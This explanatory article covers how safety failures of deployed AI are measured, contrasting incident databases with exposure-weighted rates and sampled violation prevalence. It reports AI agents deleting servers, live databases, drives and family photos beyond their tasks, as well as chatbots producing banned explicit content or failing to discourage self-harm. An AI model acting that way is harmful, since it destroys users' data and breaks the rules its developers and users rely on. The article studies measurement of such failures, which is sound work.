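# Exposure-weighted metrics and incident counts as measures of safety failures in deployed AI

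## What counts as a failure, an exposure and a rate

AI systems in public use sometimes break their makers' rules or hurt people. One way to measure how often this happens is to count incidents, the separate events that somebody noticed and recorded. Exposure-weighted metrics instead measure failures relative to the amount of use, such as the number of conversations, views or miles driven, and account for how many people each failure reached, how long it lasted and how bad it was. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, because a product that fails less often per use can still produce more recorded harm if enough new people start using it.

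In a dispute in August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content, which Anthropic bans, in 10 of 10 test attempts. Anthropic answered that such use makes up less than 0.1% of the total. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of TechCrunch's attempts and the second is a share of all use.

TechCrunch was estimating p, the chance that the model complies when somebody asks for banned content. If d is the share of all use in which somebody asks, then the share that ends in banned content is d × p. If d is below 0.001, d × p is also below 0.001 even when p is 1, so Anthropic's figure is compatible with a model that never refuses. If Anthropic meant only the cases in which the model complied, the 0.1% limit applies to d × p, and p can still be anything up to 1.

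If TechCrunch's ten tries were independent and each had the same chance of success, ten successes rule out, at 95% confidence, any p below about 74% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). That is strong evidence about requests like TechCrunch's but no evidence about how many people make them. Anthropic's percentage does not give a total. In 100 million conversations, a share just under 0.1% would be nearly 100,000 conversations. Judging whether the safeguard works requires p, and estimating how much banned material the model produces in a month also requires d and the volume of use.

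An earlier figure from the same company shows how much such a percentage depends on what goes into it. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put romantic or sexual roleplay at less than 0.1% of conversations. According to Anthropic's appendix, the sample was 4,459,238 randomly chosen conversations from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, so the figure represents fewer than about 4,500 conversations. But the researchers had first excluded content creation, including stories and fictional dialogue, and they kept roleplay only where the human had sent at least four messages. The 0.1% therefore leaves out explicit short stories but includes chaste romantic roleplay, which would not break a rule against explicit content.

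Anthropic also attributed the low figure partly to training that discourages such interactions. This makes d depend on p, because people ask less for what they expect the model to refuse. A small share of use measured while a safeguard holds is therefore a poor guide to the share after users learn that the safeguard doesn't hold.

### Failures, incidents and exposures

A failure is an output or action of a deployed AI system that breaks a stated rule or causes harm. TechCrunch's ten outputs were failures because each broke a rule. An incident is a harm or near harm involving an AI system that someone has recorded as a separate event, and the ten outputs were probably not incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes chatbot responses that are merely false or offensive from that public archive, and by default it also excludes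 errors that stay inside testing. The ten outputs therefore amount to a 100% failure rate when such outputs were requested and belong to a category that makes up less than 0.1% of use, but they add nothing to the incident count unless they harmed someone.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July that year, and adopted one that covers near misses as well as harms. Atherton and McGregor's guide also includes near misses, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, where harm happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could, so the same near miss can be classified differently depending on the definition used.

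An incident also does not require a malfunction. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the database's founders chose not to use "accidents", "failures" or "malfunctions" because those words exclude intentional harms. A voice-cloning program that helps a fraudster may be working as designed. It counts as a failure under the definition above only because that definition includes harmful outputs that break no rule.

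*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines an exposure as an opportunity for harm to occur. An exposure may be a video view, a message, a conversation, a mile driven, or a user-week, which is one person using a product in one week. A rate is the number of failures divided by the total number of exposures, the denominator. Most of the apparent disagreement between TechCrunch and Anthropic comes from their different denominators, which were ten requests for TechCrunch and all use for Anthropic.

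The last basic term is reporting propensity, the chance that a harm is noticed and recorded once it has occurred. It varies a good deal with the kind of harm and who caused it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of recorded incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about harms to children that develop slowly. A growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a journalist or a court could date, so it tends to go uncounted however common it is.

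### From exposures to recorded incidents

These quantities fit together in a single identity:

N = E × r × h × q

Here N is the number of recorded incidents in a period, E the number of exposures, r the number of failures per exposure, h the chance that a failure causes harm, and q the chance that the harm is recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe raw counts as a mixture of reporting propensity, exposure, and harm per exposure. The identity splits harm per exposure into r and h because many failures hurt nobody, and a company that samples its own outputs for rule-breaking learns r but not h.

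The formula holds by construction, because everything except N cancels in E × (failures ÷ E) × (harms ÷ failures) × (N ÷ harms). If a database includes near harms, h has to include them too. One record can also stand for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues found entries in the AI Incident Database that each contained hundreds. In such cases, q is better read as records per harm than as a probability.

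Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year. The next year, use triples, the developer halves the failure rate, and journalists become twice as likely to report a given harm, while the chance that a failure causes harm stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures (E) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Failures per exposure (r) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × 0.5 |
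| Failures (E × r) | 100,000 | 150,000 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm (h) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | none |
| Harms (E × r × h) | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that a harm is recorded (q) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents (N) | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents involving an AI system can triple in a year even as its failure rate per use halves and the number of people harmed rises from 1,000 to 1,500. A newspaper reader who follows the incident count would think the product had become three times as dangerous, although any single conversation would be half as likely to fail. The developer could correctly report the lower failure rate, but that figure alone would not show that more people had been harmed.

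A steady count is just as hard to interpret. If use stays level, the failure rate doubles and q halves because editors lose interest in the story, N stays the same even though the number of harms doubles. Inferring r from N requires an independent estimate of the other three terms, or at least good grounds for thinking that they stayed constant.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through a real case similar to the invented example. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted as a bad outcome any conversation in which the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No public source gives the totals, so they estimated them from surveys of web traffic, user numbers and figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations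 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On these estimates, exposures rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad outcomes rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33% while the number of failures grew by two thirds.

Over the same two years, the individual cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six, and those in the OECD's monitor rose from one to three after they removed duplicates and composite stories. Both counts tripled, as did exposure. If N and E both tripled while the failure rate fell to 0.56 of its former level, the identity implies that h × q, the chance that a failure both caused harm and reached the record, rose to about 1.8 times its former level. Mengesha and colleagues did not draw this inference, and the counts are too small to support it firmly.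 The calculation also cannot show how much of the rise came from a larger share of failures causing harm and how much from a larger share of harms being reported.

The rates are uncertain. OpenAI measured undesired responses on conversations chosen to be challenging, so 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary use, and Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The direction of change is more believable than the levels, though not certain. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight was on rising exposure with a falling rate, 10% was on both rising, and 32% was inconclusive.

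This case also raises the same issue as the dispute over Opus 4.6, because the same chatbot behavior gives very different rates depending on the denominator. The 2025 rate is 33% of at-risk conversations, but about 0.05% of all user-weeks. The second figure is a third of OpenAI's 0.15% and assumes that each at-risk user has one at-risk conversation a week.

### The metrics and who holds the data

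Outsiders can count incidents without access to a company's systems, because newspapers, court files and public databases record the events and anyone can check the entries. But they usually lack the exposure figure, E.

Violation prevalence is the estimated share of exposures that break a stated rule, usually based on a sample. Only the operator of a service can draw a proper sample, because no one else has the content and the logs. Social media platforms have done this for some years. YouTube and Snap, for example, publish a violative view rate, the share of views that are of violating content. AI companies can estimate prevalence for chatbots with a grader, an AI model that labels outputs as violating or not and can cover many more conversations than people could read.

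Time-to-mitigation is the time from a stated starting point, such as the first occurrence of a failure or its detection, to an effective fix. The company has both times in its records, but outsiders often have to use the dates of the first news story and an announcement instead.

Reach before removal is the number of people a failure reached, or the number of views it received, before someone stopped it. Platforms log views, so they can compute it directly. For private chatbot conversations, the nearest equivalent is the number of users who encountered the same fault. In both cases, only the company has the logs.

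A severity weight is a number that makes a worse harm count for more when harms are added up. Whoever adds up the harms has to choose the weight, because nobody holds it as data. The case details that would justify the choice are scattered across court files, news reports and company records.

Regulators hold some information that the public lacks and may never see. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, reports of serious incidents go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, neither of which has to publish them. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also has records of the miles they drive autonomously. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could therefore calculate incidents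 per mile and test a media-based count against the mandatory reports. Rates like this help show whether incidents are rising because a fleet is growing or because it is becoming more dangerous. McGregor illustrates the difference with driverless cars, as a technology spreading more widely while becoming safer per mile. Deepfakes have no such register, so Abraham and colleagues based their denominator on GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects they like.

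## Incident counts and what they can show

The best-known counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts AIID's entries by cause and type of harm. All three depend mostly on news reports, but AIID and the OECD use different rules to count incidents from those reports, and these rules greatly affect the totals.

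### How the databases turn news into incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in 2020. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether each one describes an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) briefly defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The decision usually depends on whether someone alleges such a harm and does not require proof that it happened, so many titles in the database contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly".

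The same article separated incidents from issues, which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. For example, the finding that slight changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software was an issue because nobody had yet exploited that weakness. The editors also planned a class called variants, for events with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident. They expected some AI systems to produce many incidents and did not want to write up each one from scratch.

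The total depends heavily on how many events the editors group into one incident. According to Abraham and colleagues, AIID held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports in October 2025, an average of between four and five reports per incident. The number of people affected per incident varies far more. In *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, Atherton (2026) lists one entry for the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and one for Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in 2023. But AI-generated airport videos of voters arriving in Kosovo take up two entries, because some supported the politician Albin Kurti and others opposed him.

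The OECD's monitor has no human editors at this stage. A company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. The OECD says a small language model then discards events that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

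The software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a harm that returns to the news with a lawsuit, a hearing and a verdict could be counted several times. The monitor's headline total also includes hazards, where the harm has not happened, while AIID excludes its similar category, issues, from its incident numbers.

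The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to classify the reports by cause, type of risk, severity and the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. It lacks any incidents that AIID's editors missed, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The tracker gives most of its trends as shares. For example, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. But a category's share can fall while its number of incidents grows. If a category went from 30% of AIID's 2024 total to 25% of its 2025 total, its count would still have risen from about 70 to about 90.

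The tracker's classifications are also uncertain. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but this was easy to do on severity because the reviewers' own agreement was so low. On the EU risk tiers, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and the best model reached the human level, but they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions.

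### The latest totals

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor counts far more incidents, with a six-month average of 326 a month and a peak of 435 in January 2026. At that average, it would count about 3,900 incidents in a year, more than ten times AIID's 2025 total.

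Other published figures from the same two databases look different again, partly because they count different things.

| Figure from | Database | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AIID | 362 in 2025 | Incidents in that year |
| TechRound, citing the news site Cybernews | AIID | 346 in 2025 | Incidents in that year |
| Atherton | AIID | 466 from August 2025 to July 2026 | New entries, whenever the event happened |
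| Stanford HAI | OECD monitor | 326 a month, on average, up to January 2026 | Incidents |
| OECD | OECD monitor | About 630 in the three weeks to 2 December 2026 | Incidents and hazards |

The gap between 362 and 346 may exist because AIID's editors keep adding incidents to past years, so a year's total depends on when someone checks it. Both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn about these additions.

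Incidents added late can noticeably change a year's total. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has 148 new entries. Of Incidents 1471 to 1592, which make up most of the list, only 41 are dated within those three months. Another 47 happened before 2026, including 37 in 2025. Those 37 would raise Stanford HAI's total for 2025 by about a tenth. The most recent year in such a series is therefore always incomplete when first published, and the rise from the year before may look smaller than it will later.

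Editors' choices about where to search can have the opposite effect. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton went back through local coverage to find earlier cases that foreign outlets had ignored. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence operations concern Kosovo. The previous batch, which Atherton described in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April, had 16 entries in a similar category. Comparing the two totals suggests that political manipulation rose by more than half in three months, but without the Kosovo entries the count would have fallen to 11. Atherton warns against such comparisons and says that clusters partly reflect what the editors researched in the period.

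These searches also correct a bias in AIID, which Stanford HAI notes leans toward English-language media and prominent cases. From February to April, Atherton searched Balkan news outlets and fact-checking services for incidents that earlier editors had missed. This work makes the database represent countries such as Kosovo and Bulgaria more fairly, but it also makes the trend in the total number of incidents harder to interpret.

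The OECD's monitor works in several languages and doesn't depend on one editor's interests, but the OECD calls it an "automated media discourse monitor" and does not check whether the articles are accurate. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator of that share is news coverage rather than use of AI systems, so it isn't an exposure-weighted measure. A month full of product launches would lower the share even if every AI system in use had become more dangerous. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks how coverage shifts between them, which is a sensible use of the data.

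Surveys can capture incidents that don't reach the news. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, though not in China, about AI incidents in their own organizations. The share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's total rose by 55%. Among the organizations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers only what managers noticed and were willing to admit, so its results also depend on reporting propensity. Still, they suggest that AIID's total can grow without more organizations having incidents.

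### A test against mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a media-based count with a more complete one, the collisions that companies must report to California. Companies must file collision reports within ten days and mileage reports once a year, and the state can penalize those that don't. Abraham and colleagues examined AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 reports, and compared the monthly counts from 2019 onward with the state's. AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions.

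The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step. AIID's count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions (0.123 squared), so it is of little help in estimating whether California had many or few collisions in a given month.

Late reporting might explain part of this. The average delay in AIID's self-driving reports was 170 days, so the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. They concluded that delay was not the main cause of the mismatch. But shifting a whole series corrects only for a delay that is about the same for every incident, so the test is less conclusive here, where delays varied widely. The curve they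 fitted to the delays implies a median of roughly 17 days, which means most reports came quickly and a few came years late.

Abraham and colleagues also tried something less demanding than matching numbers. Public-health agencies often can't count cases reliably, so they classify an outbreak by phase instead. The researchers defined six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and assigned one to each month in each series. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

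κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from the 54% of months in which AIID had no self-driving incident. Those months were put in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and they could never match because the researchers put no month of the state's data in that phase. In the remaining months, the phases agreed about a third of the time, which is still poor. A search for abrupt changes found five in the state's data and three in AIID's, and only two coincided. For instance, the state's data shifted in April 2020, probably because testing changed early in the pandemic, but AIID's series shows no such shift.

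The two sources don't cover quite the same events. Abraham and colleagues did not remove Tesla crashes, where a human supervises the car, or incidents outside California until a later step, so the AIID series in this test seems to contain events that the state's register would not. The register also contains collisions too minor for any newspaper to report. The result is strong evidence that AIID's count does not track the number of collisions, but much weaker evidence about whether AIID misses the serious ones.

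The researchers also used the mileage reports to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents per month stayed almost flat while the fleets grew, and incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month on the fitted line. That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues read the figures as a sign that more driving, and not more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. The data fit that reading but do not show that the cars became safer per mile. The rate also relies on AIID's incidents, which the same researchers had found to be almost unrelated to reported collisions, so even a clear fall would have described news coverage per mile better than crashes per mile.

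They then asked whether people who know the industry could learn more from the same reports. They read the reports and picked out three turning points in California: the first incident involving a Waymo car, in February 2016; a Cruise crash with several injuries, in June 2022; and the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, after which Cruise left the market. These do mark the arrival and departure of large fleets. But the selection relied on assuming that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow miles driven. That may well be true, but it takes for granted an answer to whether the cars are getting safer.

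### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio of real people. They used 296 incidents from AIID, based on 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. No official register could supply a denominator, so they added up the GitHub stars of eight popular deepfake programs and halved each star's weight every 24 months, assuming that old software falls out of use. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention.

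The raw count surged in 2023. After both adjustments, the rise came in March 2022, and the series then stayed above its long-run average for 43 months. The researchers concluded that harm from deepfakes had become endemic, meaning it had settled at a lasting higher level.

Stars are a weak basis for that conclusion. They don't measure how often a program is downloaded or how many fake videos it is used to make, and a fraudster can make thousands of videos with one copy of a program without starring it. Many people make deepfakes without any of the eight programs. AIID's entries include sexualized images that users of the social network X obtained from Grok, a chatbot built into the site. If people moved from open-source programs to commercial services like Grok after 2022, stars would understate the growth in use, and the adjusted series would show a rise in risk caused only by uncounted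 exposures.

Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and got the same pattern each time. But all three versions use the same star data, so the check doesn't test whether stars track actual use. The researchers accept the general point and say their phases describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools, not exposure-adjusted risk.

The choice of label also involved judgment. Under the full six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers called it "endemic and unmitigated" because they thought nobody had shown that any intervention reduces the risk structurally. The two labels would suggest quite different policies, and the incident data did not show which was right.

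Journalists have treated looser claims than these as findings. In February 2026, a post on AIID's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model. The post drew on entries that editors had happened to add in the previous three months. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline calling the post a "study" that found fraud on an industrial scale.

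### When the reporting rules change

Counts based on legally required reports have the same problem as counts based on news coverage, because they change when the people who file the reports change their practice. Companies in the United States must report apparent child sexual exploitation on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes the reports on to police. Snap (2026), the company behind Snapchat, told the US Senate's judiciary committee in a letter that it filed 1.174 million such reports in 2024 and approximately 752,000 in 2025, a fall of 36%.

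Snap attributes the fall partly to changes in how it classifies and reports cases. NCMEC passes reports in its "online enticement" category to police as a priority. Snap had applied that label whether or not it had evidence that the suspect knew the other person might be a minor. After talks with NCMEC in May 2024, it began to take such evidence into account, and within months its reports of online enticement fell by more than half. Some of the cases moved to other categories. Snap also wrote new rules for images of people whose age is unclear and for teenagers who share pictures of themselves with each other.

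We can't tell from this whether children on Snapchat were safer in 2025. The count could have fallen by 36% with no change in abuse, or the new rules could have made a real decline look larger. Snap says the remaining reports were more useful. Members of one police task force told the company that perhaps one in five of its reports had been actionable a few years earlier, compared with about one in two now. If those proportions had applied to all of Snap's reports in 2024 and 2025, the number that police could act on would have risen from about 235,000 to 376,000 while the total fell. This is a single anecdote from a company defending its record, and NCMEC told the committee in March 2026 that it still saw significant problems with reporting. But it shows how a count can fall while reporting improves.

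AI companies' disclosures of their own incidents also depend on what they look for and choose to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed nine cases of misaligned behavior by its models (Last Week in AI, 2026). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A count of OpenAI's critical incidents during the summer would have been too low, and would have risen in October without any new incident.

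These few published cases come from a much larger pool. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Many may have been trivial, and some probably never left a test environment, so it would be wrong to treat the unpublished ones as hidden incidents. Still, a company that decides which of so many episodes deserve disclosure has a great deal of control over its own incident count.

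### What counts do well

An incident count can still show the minimum amount of harm that has occurred. An accurate record of a real harm is enough to establish that it happened, however many millions of conversations went well, and even if nobody knows the exposure, the failure rate or the reporting propensity. But AIID's entries are allegations, some of them describe near misses, and in many cases people only suspect that AI was involved. The OECD's monitor can list a single harm more than once. A careful user has to remove these cases before treating the count as a minimum. The remaining count is usually far below the true number, since most harms never reach a journalist and a single entry can represent 8,000 wrongly banned users.

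Incident records are also useful for revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure. A company that samples its chatbot's outputs has to decide beforehand what its grader should look for, whereas journalists and users report whatever went wrong. From February to April 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of failures by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One reportedly deleted the servers, database and backups of an online course platform. Another wiped a user's entire drive while trying to clear a temporary folder, and a third deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

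Atherton put seven incidents in this group. That is too few to estimate how often agents destroy data, and they are difficult to compare with the next batch because Atherton merged the category with cybersecurity for May to July. A developer can still conclude from them that such failures occur in ordinary use and that a test for them would be worth writing.

The detail in each record helps people decide what to do next. An agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, reportedly deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. This suggests keeping agents that work on the copy from accessing the original. In another case, a sepsis alert, purportedly from an AI system, called for intravenous fluid that may have been inappropriate for a kidney dialysis patient, and a clinician reportedly prevented the treatment. A hospital can learn from the account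 that its human check worked and how close the patient came to harm, which it could not learn from a monthly error rate.

Outsiders can also do all of this without a company's permission. Atherton, for example, used local news to document election videos in Kosovo. This makes counts especially useful when a company has reason not to disclose its failure rate.

One well-documented event can justify action before anyone has calculated a rate. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving, and regulators in several states opened investigations. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars struck two pedestrians in December 2025. Abraham and colleagues point out that the response to the Uber crash was possible because a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits. Deepfake software has no such operator,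 and thousands of people copied it before any regulator took an interest, so nobody can suspend it, however good the incident records are.

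## Violation prevalence on social media platforms

Social media companies can estimate violation prevalence from their own logs, without relying on journalists to notice failures. Software finds much of the banned material on these sites, and each view of banned material is one that the software failed to prevent, so violation prevalence partly measures how well a deployed AI system works.

YouTube introduced its violative view rate (VVR) in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, which put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. YouTube also said in the announcement that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content, though that percentage presumably leaves out violations nobody found. A sample of views can reveal some of them, because reviewers also look at unflagged videos.

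### How YouTube estimates the rate

Google, which owns YouTube, paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review YouTube's method for estimating its violative view rate. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that YouTube samples views rather than videos, and counts a view whenever someone watches a video for any length of time. A video with a million views is therefore a million times as likely to enter the sample as a video with one. Banned videos that nobody watches add nothing to the rate, however many there are, but a single popular one can raise it.

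Trained reviewers then judge each sampled video against YouTube's rules. They can consult more experienced colleagues or language specialists. YouTube waits 14 days after the quarter ends before using their decisions, which leaves time to correct mistakes. With a simple random sample, the estimated rate would be the share of sampled views that the reviewers labeled as violating.

But violations are rare, so a simple random sample has to be very large. If p is the true rate and n is the number of sampled views, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

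m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a margin of plus or minus 20% of the rate itself, m has to equal 0.2p, which gives:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

At a true rate of 0.01%, the required sample is about 960,000 views, while at 0.2% it is about 48,000. Either sample would contain about 96 violating views. The precision depends on how many violations turn up, so reviewers have to watch more acceptable videos when violations are rarer.

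YouTube saves some of this work through stratified sampling, dividing the views into groups and sampling each group separately. A machine-learning classifier scores videos from 0 to 1, with a higher score suggesting a greater chance of a violation. YouTube sorts the scored videos into four risk groups and puts videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. It samples the riskier groups more heavily, so they make up a larger share of the sample than of all views. Each day it adjusts the sample sizes based on violation rates from the previous 90 days.

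Barnett illustrated this with an invented population in which 0.2% of views are violating. He took a day's sample of 4,000 views, the number YouTube uses, and divided it among the groups by YouTube's method. The last column is derived from his figures.

| Group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views reviewed | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
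| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| All views | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | about 24 |

Reviewers would find about 24 violations, compared with 8 in a simple random sample of the same size. But 24 out of 4,000 is 0.6%, three times the true rate, because the sample contains too many risky videos. YouTube therefore multiplies each group's rate by the group's share of all views and adds up the results:

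(0.80 × 0.05%) + (0.10 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 1%) + (0.01 × 5%) + (0.04 × 0.25%) = 0.20%

In this example, the standard deviation of a day's estimate is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views a day to be as precise, so the grouping saves roughly 40% of the reviewers' work. One day's estimate is still imprecise, with a margin of error of about half the rate. Over the 91 days of a quarter, the margin shrinks to about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published at the time. Barnett also tried nine groups instead of five. This lowered the standard deviation only to 0.052, and he concluded that five were enough.

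YouTube reviews about 364,000 views a quarter, and even that sample would be barely large enough to measure a rate of 0.01%. If the grouping helped as much as in Barnett's example, the margin of error would be about a quarter of the rate.

Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and his calculations support that verdict on the design. He did not have YouTube's data or code, and he did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the reviewers were consistently wrong. Barnett's conclusion also misstates the VVR as about 0.01%, which is the margin of error in his own table; the rate in that table is 0.18%.

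### The published rates

According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, the VVR fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a separate rate for each kind of violation. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of that year, prevalence "remained consistent across most problem areas", but nudity fell on Facebook and violent and graphic content rose on both sites. Snap reported an overall rate of 0.01% for Snapchat in the second half of 2025.

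| Platform | What the rate covers | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | All violations except spam | Last quarter of 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| YouTube | All violations except spam | Last quarter of 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |
| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
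| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Snapchat | Overall rate | Second half of 2025 | 0.01% |

These figures are not a safety ranking of the platforms, because each company has its own rules and definition of a view. Facebook's rates also cover single categories, so its total across all categories must be at least as high as the highest of them. Because of rounding, a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so Snapchat's rate could nearly triple without changing the published figure.

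Comparing one company's rates over time is safer, but it can also mislead. YouTube's rate fell from about 0.20% to 0.10% between the second and third quarters of 2021, far more than sampling error could explain. The drop might reflect better enforcement or a change in measurement, and the table of rates doesn't separate the two. Google says that it keeps improving its methodology and that each figure reflects the method in use at the time.

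Small changes between reports can also add up. When Meta published its first figures after loosening its moderation in January 2025, it said that prevalence had largely stayed the same. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted two exceptions. One was violent and graphic content, for which the lower end of the earlier prevalence range was 0.06%. By the second quarter of 2026, the lower end was 0.20%. Meta attributed the most recent part of that rise to "real world events".

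### Does a lower rate mean less harm?

The case for using prevalence as a measure of safety depends on four premises:

1. Harm follows viewing, so a violation does more harm the more people see it.
2. The sample represents what people see.
3. The company's rules track harm.
4. Reviewers apply the rules in the same way from one period to the next.

If all four hold, a falling rate means less harm per view.

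YouTube compared two banned videos to argue that harm is linked to viewing. One stays up for more than a day and gets 100 views, while the other reaches thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. The second probably does more damage, although YouTube removed it faster. This argument is convincing for material that harms the viewer, such as gore or dangerous medical advice, but less convincing when the victim is somebody else. A death threat can frighten its target even if nobody else reads it, and a fake nude image wrongs the person in it even before it spreads. A single rate also gives every violating view the same weight, which is one reason to publish a separate rate for severe harms, as Snap does.

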